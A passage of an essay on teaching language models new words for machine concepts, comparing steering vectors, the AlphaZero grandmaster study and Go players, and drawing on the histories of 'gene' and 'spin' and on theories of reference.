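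This fits the experiment better than "a dread vector" does. Replies that a detailed prompt made "evil but not dreadful" also had high projections, only slightly lower than those of the dreadful replies, so the vector responds to both. The acting explanation is incomplete too. If melodrama in the original evil replies fully explained the result, the neologism trained on them should also have been described as gloomy, but it was described as evil. Steering may have exaggerated a part of the mixture that was faint in the original text. The experimenters don't report projections for other strong styles, such as melodramatic but cheerful text, which would show whether the vector responds to dread in particular or to many moods.

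The AxBench results help here because they separate detecting a concept from producing it. The vector worked for making Qwen evil, but as a detector it would give false alarms on gloomy prose, which could matter to anyone who uses persona vectors to watch for changes in a model's character.

### Choosing between them

Steering vectors suit concepts that a few dozen contrasting texts can illustrate, when the goal is to adjust the concept's strength gradually or detect it without generating text. They also suit a feature that a researcher has found in the network but can't yet describe, because the vector already exists, while a neologism would need examples. A neologism is better when the reply has to stay fluent, when the concept has to appear in a sentence with others, or when users can't alter the model's activations. Where a plain English prompt already works, AxBench suggests trying that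 first.

When a new word is used to check a steering vector, the model's definition of the word is a hypothesis that still has to be tested on the vector. The evil experiment is somewhat convincing because the experimenters did this. They turned the description into new text that kept the suspected concept but removed the labelled one, then measured the vector's response. They also trained a word on ordinary examples of the labelled concept, which a careful check should include. Such a check should also try several unrelated styles, which they don't report doing.

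## Whether people can learn words for machine concepts

The experiments so far taught new words to models. What a person would need to learn about such a word depends on how they want to use it. For example, ~good is the word for answers that Gemma would grade as good. Anyone can use it as a tool by typing "Give me a ~good answer", without knowing what it means. Recognising a ~good answer is harder, because the person would have to tell which of two answers Gemma would grade higher. To think with the word, they would have to reason about cases they hadn't seen. They might expect Gemma to mark down a correct answer that disputes the question's premise, for example, and stop relying on its grades for trick questions.

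Someone who can do one of these things may not be able to do the others. Africa and Holmes found that models trained to act on a new word usually couldn't pick out examples of it, and people might have the same trouble.

Nearly all the evidence on neologisms is about using them as tools, and the standard of success that Hewitt and colleagues propose requires little more than that. No published study seems to have taught people the meaning of a trained neologism and then tested them on it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, make a similar complaint about research on people working with AI generally. A basic test would need few resources. Researchers could show volunteers some answers written with ~good and some without, then ask them to pick the ~good answer in 20 new pairs. Someone guessing would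 get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment on words that people coined. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), non-native speakers wrote with recent neologisms after getting an AI-written definition, rewrite or explanation. The study also included a control group, and native speakers rated how well the writing suited its context. The group with explanations did best, and examples written entirely by AI were rated no higher than theirs. But someone already knew what those words meant and could explain them, which is not the case for the most interesting machine concepts.

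### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The closest evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

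AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations, so it ends up with a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The team recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line and looked for a direction that was stronger throughout the preferred one. To keep each concept simple, they wanted the vector $v$ whose entries had the smallest total size:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \leq T$$

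Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation vector after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the one after $t$ moves of a rejected line. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so the working version presumably requires some margin. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the team used positions on which two versions of it disagreed. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

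This produced many candidates, and most were useless or already familiar. The team first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they found positions that illustrated it. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil, choosing the latest one that agreed with the full program on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained the pupil on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

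The second filter was novelty. The team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted from each set a list of independent patterns in the activations. They then measured how well each list could rebuild a concept's vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

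The $u_i^{h}$ are patterns from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are patterns from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of patterns used. A positive score means that AlphaZero's patterns do better than the human ones. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested, and this filter removed another 27.1%. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

The novelty score compares games, and it can't show what people know. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass.

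The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The team never named the concepts or showed the players labels saying which concept a puzzle belonged to.

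| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in the first test and two of four in a later one. In one of the puzzles from the first test, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that loses without the pawn on h6.

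Every element of that plan is familiar to a strong player. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, since people habitually value things like material and king safety. They also say it is unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something that nobody in the study could put into words.

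Four grandmasters is a very small sample, and they had no control group, although the pupil networks did. Grandmasters who had spent the same time on random AlphaZero positions might have improved just as much, simply by learning to look for odd, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it.

The published statistics also look too favourable. Across the 13 concepts the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But 13 whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 have squares that sum to at least 25, so an ordinary standard error would be at least

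$$\sqrt{\frac{25 - 13 \times 0.846^2}{13 \times 12}} \approx 0.32$$

and the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still fair evidence that the players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. It is much weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

The study also can't show whether words help. Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid needing a shared language, and the players improved without one. Names might still have helped, at least by making it clear which puzzles belonged together. Giving half the players a made-up name for each concept would test this.

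### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, but with less control over what people were learning. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of human decisions stayed fairly uniform for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other champions in 2017. Players also started introducing new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, novel moves contributed less to good play than familiar ones, but afterwards novelty was associated with better decisions.

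Professionals played these games without a machine's help, so they must have absorbed something they could use on their own, but it's harder to say what. A Go program rates the quality of their play, so a player who memorised the openings it rates highly would score well without understanding them. We also can't observe how much players would have improved after 2016 without AlphaGo.

The Go players managed this without any new vocabulary from the machine. They had thousands of examples, strong opponents, and other players to discuss the moves with. A trained neologism currently comes with none of these.

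### Which new words last

Most newly coined words fall out of use. In *Predicting New Words* (2002), the linguist Allan Metcalf listed five factors that help a new word survive: how often people use it, how unobtrusive it is, how varied its users and situations are, whether it gives rise to other forms, and whether the thing it names lasts.

Later studies of online forums support the emphasis on variety. Eduardo Altmann, Janet Pierrehumbert and Adilson Motter (2011) found that, in internet discussion groups, the range of people who used a word and the range of topics they used it for predicted its rise or fall far better than its frequency did. Ian Stewart and Jacob Eisenstein (2018) found that non-standard words on Reddit grew faster and survived longer if they appeared in more linguistic contexts. In their data, spread across many people mattered less than earlier work had suggested.

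Trained neologisms do badly by these standards. A word that works best in "Give me a ~c answer" has a single linguistic context, although varied training helps. It can also be used in fewer situations, because its embedding exists in only one model. A colleague who uses another model can't use the word with it, and when a company replaces the model, someone has to train the word again.

They are also hard to remember. People usually build a new word from old parts that hint at its meaning. *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (tsvibt, 2023), a forum essay on how people make words, gives the example of the Hupa people of California, who after the Gold Rush named the train with a word meaning "by itself it runs around" and the telegraph with one meaning "by itself it talks". Only a few words, such as *Kodak* and *googol*, are made from scratch. A neologism like ~c also gives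 people no hint, because its meaning is in a vector that nobody can read. Researchers can attach a helpful label, but to choose an accurate one they would already need to know much of what the word means.

New words are hard for both people and models that haven't learned them. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a nearly synonymous neologism almost halved the quality of machine translation on average. Neologism learning removes this difficulty for one model, but not for people.

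AI researchers have successfully coined words of their own. *Grokking* comes from *grok*, which Robert Heinlein invented for a 1961 novel to mean understanding something completely. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues used it for a strange pattern in training. A small network learned its arithmetic examples almost perfectly within about 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on problems it hadn't seen. Anthropic researchers coined *induction head* for a part of a model's attention that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model write "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

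"Grokking" and "induction head" both meet a frequent need, and anyone in the field can test for what they describe. Researchers can spot grokking on a graph of training progress. To find an induction head, they can feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice and see which heads, on the second pass, attend to the token that followed the current one on the first. People use both terms to recognise new cases and reason about them, but no one has tested whether people can do the same with neologisms.

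But these are human concepts about machines. Someone noticed a pattern, described it and then named it. These examples support the claim that new words make it easier to talk about AI, but they are weak evidence on whether a person could start with a word for something a model has learned and work out what it means.

### What a learner can reach

Whether a person can learn a concept also depends on what they already know. Vygotsky called the range of things a learner can manage only with help the zone of proximal development. Hewitt and colleagues want new words to name things in that zone. They suspect that the components other researchers find inside networks may lie outside it, since no one chose them with a learner in mind. Schut and colleagues recruited chess champions with the zone in mind, assuming that only people at the frontier of chess could learn what lies just beyond it.

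The zone differs from learner to learner, so a word within one person's reach may be out of another's. The AlphaZero study estimated which concepts were within reach by using an earlier version of AlphaZero, which has the same architecture as its teacher and behaves much like it. The grandmasters' scores fell on two of the 13 concepts that passed this filter. With so few puzzles this could be chance, but a concept that is easy for a network to learn could well be hard for a person.

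Some trained vectors may not correspond to anything that a person could learn in full. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt of 256 vectors that gets a model most of the way to imitating a version of itself with further training in mathematics. The paper concludes that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words", but it also reports that the vectors work mainly by making the model check its intermediate results, an instruction any student can follow. Most of the remaining effect came from the model attending to the vectors directly as it wrote its answer, and a person has no equivalent of this. A neologism is a single vector, so it has less room for effects that words can't convey, but it probably has some. People may therefore be able to learn the gist of a machine concept but not all of it.

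### Lessons from the model itself

The imagined chess program that teaches a player super_chess_37 is an example of what Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability. They define it by three properties: the model offers help without waiting for the right question, the exchange takes many turns, and the model and the person each build up an understanding of the other. The model's understanding of the person lets it explain things at the right level, instead of guessing what the person needs or writing very long explanations to cover every possibility. The purpose is for the person to understand the model.

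Interactive teaching would suit neologisms well. A user could ask a model what ~good means, object that the definition doesn't fit some answer, and ask for a harder example. Schut and colleagues suggest that chess players could similarly try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. This kind of teaching is also becoming more practical because models can now explain their moves in English (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

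The main difficulty is evaluating such lessons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one and it's hard to isolate what affected the outcome. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. Kim and colleagues propose ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check. The summary would help people agree on what the model had said, but wouldn't show that it was true.

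Chess ideas can be tested in play, because bad ones lose games. For a word like ~good, an equivalent test would be whether the learner can predict, without the tutor, which of several new answers the model will prefer. As a control, other learners could have the same conversation about a new word whose embedding had not been trained. If they predicted equally well, the trained word would not have helped.

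Because human volunteers are slow and expensive, Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for them. That is risky here because a model could learn from a lesson that would teach a person nothing. The description *lack*, for example, made Gemini's answers shorter just as it did Gemma's.

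## How "gene" and "spin" were named before they were understood

A volunteer who could reliably pick out ~good answers, but couldn't say what they have in common, would be in roughly the position geneticists were in around 1909. Geneticists could predict which traits would appear in offspring, and they had just begun to use the word *gene* for whatever was responsible, but none of them knew what it was. Physicists began to discuss the *spin* of the electron in 1925, and nearly all of them soon gave up the picture they had in mind, but both words are still in daily use.

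Philosophers of science call words like "gene" and "spin" theoretical terms, which name things nobody observes directly and depend on a theory for their meaning. These two words are a precedent for naming what a machine has learned, though making them useful took much more than a set of examples.

### A word with the theory cut off

In the 1850s and 1860s Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of garden pea that differed in only one or a few traits, and counted large numbers of offspring. When he crossed two pure varieties, all the hybrids showed the trait of the same parent. When he bred from the hybrids, the other parent's trait came back in about a quarter of the plants. The usual explanation is that a plant carries two copies of something that decides the trait and passes on one of them at random. A hybrid has one copy of each kind, so the chance that an offspring gets the hidden kind from both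 parents is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* notes that Mendel wrote of "elements" in the germ cells but didn't think he had found laws of heredity. He was unsure whether his results held for anything except peas.

Several botanists got similar results in 1900, and biologists needed a word for the thing that parents pass on. Some used "factor". Hugo de Vries had "pangen", his name for particles that he thought moved out of the cell's nucleus. He had adapted it from Charles Darwin's pangenesis, a hypothesis in which cells all over the body shed particles that collect in the sex organs. In 1909 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen shortened "pangen" to "gen" because he wanted a word for the unit of heredity that didn't imply these theories, as Liu (2026) recounts in *100 years of the theory of the gene*.

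Johannsen used "gene" to mean only that "something" in the germ cells helps to determine a property of the organism. In a translation quoted in *Queer Genes*, he calls the word "completely free from any hypothesis". That isn't quite true, because the same sentence describes the things he is naming as "unique, separate, and thereby independent", and their independence was a hypothesis that failed within about two years.

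Thomas Hunt Morgan found that his fruit flies inherited certain traits together more often than the half of cases expected by chance, but not always. He concluded that the genes for these traits sit in a row on the same chromosome, a threadlike body in the cell's nucleus, and that paired chromosomes sometimes swap pieces. The further apart two genes are, the more often a swap separates them. If swaps separate genes A and B in 5% of offspring, B and C in 3%, and A and C in about 8%, then B lies between A and C. Morgan's group mapped the fly's chromosomes this way without seeing a gene. Genes had turned out not to be inherited independently, but geneticists kept the word and changed the theory.

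Morgan guessed in 1926 that a gene was probably a particle of protein. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine* (1934), he said that geneticists didn't agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that it made no difference at the level of their experiments. This sounds more like indifference than doubt, though people often cite it as doubt. The breeding results were the same either way, and he could say which chromosome a gene belonged to without knowing what the gene was made of.

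In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA is the substance that can make harmless bacteria virulent, and so carries heredity in them. In 1953, 44 years after Johannsen coined "gene", James Watson and Francis Crick proposed DNA's double-helix structure, which suggested how the molecule could be copied.

### One word, several things

By 1953, scientists seemed to have found what the placeholder word "gene" referred to. But as they learned more about DNA, they found that no single thing in it did everything they expected of genes.

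Classical geneticists had treated the gene as the unit that mutates, that chromosomes swap, and that has a function. Seymour Benzer's work on viruses in the 1950s showed that mutations happen at many places within a gene. In 1957 he proposed separate words for the units of mutation, exchange and function: *muton*, *recon* and *cistron*. Only *cistron* caught on to any extent, and the vaguer word "gene" is still widely used.

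In the 1970s biologists found that plant and animal cells cut parts out of the RNA copy of a gene before using it, and that they can join the remaining parts in different ways. One stretch of DNA can therefore give rise to several proteins, and one protein can draw on separate stretches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "gene" now covers at least two ideas, which the philosopher Lenny Moss calls gene-P and gene-D. A gene-P is any difference in the hereditary material that predicts a difference in a trait. A "gene for blue eyes" is a gene-P, and many different changes to the DNA can count as one. A gene-D is a particular stretch of DNA that the developing organism uses to make products. It has a definite sequence but is not tied to a single trait, since the same stretch may be active in many tissues.

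In 1992 the philosopher Philip Kitcher wrote, half-jokingly, that a gene is "anything a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". Biologists can work with such a loose word because context usually makes clear which idea they mean, and because they often use a gene-P to find the stretch of DNA they want to study. The word is useful partly because it is loose, which may be uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to coin exact words for machine concepts.

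### The electron that couldn't turn fast enough

Atoms give off light at sharp frequencies, which appear as lines in a spectrum. A magnetic field splits these lines, and classical theory predicted that each would split into two or three. In 1897 Thomas Preston photographed zinc and cadmium lines that split into more than three. Caruso and Oguri (2025), in *Uma breve história do spin*, call his discovery the first evidence of the electron's spin, 28 years before physicists proposed it.

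Wolfgang Pauli came close to an explanation at the turn of 1925, when he assigned four quantum numbers to each electron in an atom and ruled that no two electrons in the same atom could share all four. The fourth number had only two possible values, and he insisted that no classical picture could describe it. Samuel Goudsmit, a student in Leiden, rewrote the scheme so that this number was always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. Much later, in *The discovery of the electron spin*, Goudsmit said that a good physicist would have noticed right then that the electron had spin, but he hadn't. He could use the symbol correctly, and it simplified the physics, but he didn't yet know that it described the electron's spin.

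George Uhlenbeck, his fellow student, had spent three years in Rome as a private tutor and knew little about recent atomic physics. He recalls in *Fifty Years of Spin* that Pauli's scheme seemed like "abracadabra" to him. But he had learned that each quantum number corresponds to a degree of freedom, a way in which the electron can move. He thought a fourth number must mean a further way to move, so the electron must be rotating. Goudsmit asked him what a degree of freedom was, and also saw that the idea fitted a new scheme for hydrogen's spectral lines that the two had published a few weeks earlier.

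Their one-page letter of October 1925, written in German, refers to the electron's "own rotation". The word *spin* appears in their English letter, *Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra*, which *Nature* printed the following February. In the German letter, they wrote that working out the idea in numbers would depend heavily on the choice of electron model. They didn't choose one, but they listed requirements for any model, including that the electron's rotation produce twice as much magnetism per unit of angular momentum (the quantity of rotation) as its motion around the nucleus does.

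Uhlenbeck took the idea to Hendrik Lorentz, the leading Dutch physicist, who came back a week later with a stack of calculations and bad news. A simple version of the problem fits in a few lines. Treat the electron as a solid, uniform ball of mass $m$ and radius $r$, whose equator moves at speed $v$. Its angular momentum is $\tfrac{2}{5}mrv$, and the spectra require this to equal $\hbar/2$, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. So

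$$\frac{2}{5}mrv = \frac{\hbar}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{5\hbar}{4mr}$$

For the radius, physicists of the time used $r = e^2/mc^2$, where $e$ is the electron's charge and $c$ the speed of light. This is about $2.82 \times 10^{-13}$ centimetres, roughly the size at which the energy of the electron's electric field would account for its whole mass. Putting it into the formula gives

$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{5}{4}\cdot\frac{\hbar c}{e^2} \approx \frac{5}{4} \times 137 \approx 171$$

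The surface would have to move at about 170 times the speed of light, and nothing can exceed that speed. (Uhlenbeck remembered Lorentz's figure as ten times. Lorentz had also argued that the magnetic energy required a radius at least ten times larger, and a hollow shell of that size would turn at about ten times the speed of light, so Uhlenbeck may have merged the two steps.)

Uhlenbeck now wanted to withdraw the letter, but his teacher Paul Ehrenfest had already sent it. Ehrenfest told him that he and Goudsmit were young enough to get away with a stupid mistake.

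A solid ball with the electron's spin would need a radius more than 171 times the classical electron radius to keep its surface below the speed of light, but experiments have found no sign that the electron has any size or internal structure. Batra and Hübsch (2012), in *On the Mirage of the Classical Electron of Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit*, add that a charged body spinning like this would fly apart within about $10^{-31}$ seconds.

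### What survived of the picture

Niels Bohr dismissed Lorentz's objections as "just classical difficulties" that a proper quantum theory would remove. He worried more that the predicted splitting of the spectral lines was too large by a factor of two, which Werner Heisenberg had pointed out within days of the letter's publication. In early 1926 Llewellyn Thomas traced the discrepancy to a relativistic effect that everyone, including Einstein, had overlooked. Pauli, who had been calling the idea a false doctrine, then gave in and built spin into quantum mechanics as a two-valued wave function. In 1928 Paul Dirac's equation for the electron gave the right angular momentum and the doubled magnetism without treating the electron as a spinning ball.

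Physicists kept the word *spin*, though Caruso and Oguri think "intrinsic angular momentum" might have been a better name because it wouldn't tempt anyone to imagine an extended body turning. They consider it as pointless to object to *spin* as to *atom*, which comes from the Greek for "indivisible" but now names something physicists routinely split.

Not everyone accepts that the picture of a rotating electron was entirely wrong. *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"* (2007) points out that nobody had worked out exactly whether a classical model must break relativity, because physicists had already stopped expecting classical models to work. Sebens (2018), in *How Electrons Spin*, argues that the classical radius is a poor choice for the calculation above. It puts all the electron's mass in the surrounding field, and a ball with no mass has no angular momentum however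 fast it turns. In his account, the electron is a spread-out field whose mass and charge really circulate. The charge moves twice as fast as the mass, which gives the doubled magnetism without anything exceeding the speed of light. This is a minority interpretation of equations that everyone accepts, so physicists can disagree over whether electrons rotate while agreeing on every measured fact about spin.

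The picture of a spinning electron was also useful for a time. Ralph Kronig had the same idea months before Uhlenbeck but dropped it after Pauli ridiculed it. Pauli's own quantum number, which had no picture attached, was closer to the final theory, but Uhlenbeck needed the wrong picture to see that the number described a property of the electron. So a misleading name isn't always worse than a neutral one, provided that other people can check the numbers behind it.

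### Defining a word by its place in a theory

Philosophers have given two main answers to how a word can refer to something that its users describe wrongly or can't describe at all. The older one treats a theoretical term as shorthand for whatever plays a certain role in a theory. Frank Ramsey provided the logical device in the 1920s, Rudolf Carnap developed it, and David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) turned it into a method of definition.

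Lewis divides the vocabulary of a new theory into the words it introduces and the words people already understood. The second group needn't describe observations. It includes any word, however technical, that was in use before the theory came along. Here is a toy theory of pea colour from around 1909, which introduces the single new word *gene*:

- $P$: every plant carries genes in pairs.
- $S$: each parent passes on one gene from its pair, at random, to each offspring.
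- $D$: the pair decides the colour of the peas, and where the two genes differ, yellow hides green.

To get the Ramsey sentence, replace *gene* with a variable and claim only that something fits:

$$\exists x\,\big[P(x) \wedge S(x) \wedge D(x)\big]$$

In words, there is something that plants carry in pairs, that each parent passes on at random, and that determines colour in this way. This sentence doesn't use the new word, yet it still implies that a quarter of the hybrids' offspring will have green peas. Ramsey's insight was that, in general, a theory rewritten without its new terms in this way has all the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original.

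The definition then follows:

$$\text{gene} = \text{the one } x \text{ such that } P(x) \wedge S(x) \wedge D(x)$$

If exactly one kind of thing plays this role, *gene* refers to it. If nothing does, the word refers to nothing, though it still has a meaning, as *Santa Claus* does. Lewis says it also refers to nothing if several kinds of thing play the role equally well, because picking one would be arbitrary. Carnap would have let the word refer to one of them without specifying which.

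On this account, Johannsen could use *gene* sensibly because he knew the role genes play, even though he didn't know that DNA fills it. Once chemists show that certain stretches of DNA play that role, it follows without further assumption that genes are stretches of DNA.

According to Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), the main puzzle about such definitions is what goes into the role, since nothing seems to settle which of a theory's assumptions count. If the toy theory had included Johannsen's claim that genes are independent of one another, Morgan's flies would have shown that there are no genes. Lewis lets a term name whatever comes closest to fitting the role, if it comes close enough. That is sensible, but deciding what is close enough raises the same puzzle.

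His rule about several candidates is awkward for biology too. The gene that predicts a trait and the gene that makes a product are different things, but both come close to the classical role. Taken strictly, the rule implies that modern biologists refer to nothing when they say "gene", which is hard to believe given that they edit genes.

The account also makes it hard to explain how two scientists with rival theories can disagree. William Bateson, one of the first Mendelians, rejected the idea that genes were parts of chromosomes, and Morgan's group defended it. If each side's theory defined its own word "gene", the two sides were talking past each other. The philosopher Richard Burian, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that the dispute makes sense only if both sides were referring to the same thing.

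### Attaching a word to a cause

The newer answer handles that case better. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people attach a word like *gold* directly to its object. On their account, someone points to samples and uses the word for whatever kind of stuff they are. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones, and their uses refer to the same kind because they trace back to that first occasion. Speakers can be wrong about gold without changing what the word refers to, and chemists can later discover that the samples are an element with 79 protons.

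Most speakers can use the word *gold* without being able to tell gold from a good imitation. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his two words still referred to different trees because he relied on people who could. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people use *gene* in the same way.

Nobody can see a gene with the naked eye, so the word has to be defined by the gene's effects. *Gene* refers to whatever causes the regular patterns of inheritance in peas, and *spin* to whatever makes spectral lines split. On this view, Bateson and Morgan were arguing about the same thing, and Uhlenbeck's word already named a real property even though he wrongly pictured it as the rotation of a ball.

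The main weakness is that a sample or an effect doesn't single out one kind. A gold ring is also a metal object, a yellow object and a piece of jewellery, so pointing at it doesn't settle which kind is meant. Likewise, the cause of green peas is a stretch of DNA, but also a chromosome, a germ cell and a parent plant. Speakers need at least a rough description, such as "the part that makes the difference", to narrow the options. That description brings theory back in, and it may still not settle the reference. Kitcher suggests that early Mendelians may have been picking out any part of a chromosome that could make a heritable difference, whereas molecular biologists pick out templates for functional molecules. The two groups overlap but aren't the same. Marcel Weber describes the reference of *gene* as "floating", because it shifted as researchers adopted new methods and organisms.

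### Phlogiston, the word that failed

Naming a cause is not enough to make a scientific word succeed. The standard example of a failed word is *phlogiston*, which eighteenth-century chemists used for a substance they thought burning things give off. They thought wood left only light ash because its phlogiston had escaped, and a flame in a closed jar went out because the air could absorb no more. Antoine Lavoisier and others then showed that burning things take up oxygen from the air.

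Oxygen explains most of what phlogiston was supposed to explain, so on the simplest causal account of reference, *phlogiston* was always a name for oxygen. No one uses the word that way, and Lewis uses it as his example of a word that names nothing because nothing comes close to filling its role.

Kitcher gives a better account of what the chemists were doing. He holds that what fixes a word's reference can vary from one use to the next. A speaker may have a description in mind, intend to follow the community's usage, or mean the thing in front of them. Kitcher calls the full range of these ways the word's reference potential.

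In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red mercury compound, collected the gas that came off, and named it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed. If that description fixes the reference, the phrase names nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. But Priestley also breathed the gas and reported how light his chest felt. Kitcher says that when Priestley wrote about this, he was referring to the gas in his lungs, which was oxygen. So words in a bad theory can sometimes refer, and later chemists can credit Priestley with true statements about oxygen while denying that phlogiston exists.

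This is the most useful of these accounts for judging a new word because it allows the word to refer in some uses and fail to refer in others. Scientists improve the word by giving up the uses that fail. This describes *gene* well. With *spin*, they had to give up only the description "rotation of a small ball" and could keep every use tied to a measurement.

### A neologism by the same standards

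A trained neologism starts out rather like *gene* in 1909. The chosen replies in its training data are samples of what the word means, and the rejected replies show what it doesn't mean. Johannsen's contemporaries had little more than lists of plants that did and didn't show a trait. Gap closure gives the neologism a test of use, as Mendel's one-in-four ratio did for *gene*, by measuring how well the word does what it should.

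The vector for ~short also has a causal role, since it makes the model's replies short. But in the causal theory of reference, the thing named comes first and leads people to use the word. Genes made the peas green whether or not anyone had a word for them. A neologism instead brings about the replies that are then counted as evidence for it. High gap closure shows that the frozen layers can produce such replies given a suitable input, but not that the model already had one particular thing inside it for the word to name.

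The samples are also less informative than they look. Mendel's peas had a mechanism behind them for later scientists to find, but the replies for ~short had only a typed English instruction. The words ~good and "likely" are closer to *gene*, because nobody has identified what in Gemma produced the grades or what in Gemini produced the probabilities.

What neologisms mostly lack is a theory that links them to other words. Applying Lewis's recipe to one makes this plain:

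$$\text{\textasciitilde c} = \text{the one } x \text{ such that the chosen replies have } x \text{ and the rejected replies lack it}$$

This role has a single clause, so several properties can fill it at once, as they did for the one-sentence replies, and by Lewis's rule the word then names nothing. Lewis observes that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things at once but more likely to fit none. Genes had to come in pairs, be passed on at random, sit in a row and change under X-rays, and few things could do all of that. The nearest equivalent so far is the link between "likely" and "short" in the words that Hewitt and colleagues trained together. A few dozen such relations, including some that could turn out false, would begin to look like a theory.

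There are also few independent ways to detect the concept a neologism names. Morgan's maps came from counting flies, and by the 1930s biologists could match places on those maps to landmarks they saw on chromosomes under the microscope. There would have been no reason to expect a match if *gene* had been an artefact of counting. Evidence for spin came from the splitting of spectral lines in magnetic fields, the doubled lines of metals such as sodium, and a line in the helium spectrum that the older theory had ruled out. Most neologisms can be detected only through the behaviour of the model that learned the word, sometimes with another model counting or grading the results.

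There are partial exceptions. The word "likely" has a second detector, because one can compute the probability Gemini assigns to an answer without using the trained word. The "evil" steering vector and the words researchers trained to check it also gave different results. The disagreement is disappointing for the vector but a good sign for the method, since the point of a second instrument is that it can contradict the first.

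Spin also had a community of physicists who could correct one another. Within about six months of the first letter on spin, Lorentz had attacked the picture of the electron as a spinning ball, Heisenberg had found a missing factor of two, Einstein had supplied a step in the calculation and Thomas had repaired the factor. None of them had sole authority over the word. Nobody can correct Gemma in this way about ~good. A person who types ~good relies on Gemma much as Putnam relied on people who know trees, except that Gemma is the only expert and its training on the word is over. If ~good means whatever Gemma would rate highly, Gemma can't misapply the concept in its grades, though it can describe the word badly, as models often do with their new words. No second expert could notice a bad description, so the researchers have to test the descriptions themselves.

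### One kind of pea

Neologisms like ~short can refer to something outside the model that learned them, since anyone can count the words in a reply, whichever model wrote it. But English could already name that property, and only the vector is new.

The word ~good seems to refer only to Gemma's taste in answers, which makes it more like a proper name than like *gene*. A name can be perfectly good even if it refers to a single thing, as *Everest* does, but what people learn about ~good needn't apply to any other model.

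Different models might share some concepts, as the effect of *lack* on both Gemma and Gemini weakly suggests. A proper test would resemble the work of biologists after 1900, when they began crossing organisms other than peas. Researchers could train a word from the same examples in models from several companies, then compare the models on cases the examples leave open. If the examples happen to be both terse and free of lists, for instance, researchers could ask each model for a ~c answer to a question that calls for a list. As a control, they would repeat the comparison with the best English description of the examples in place of the word.

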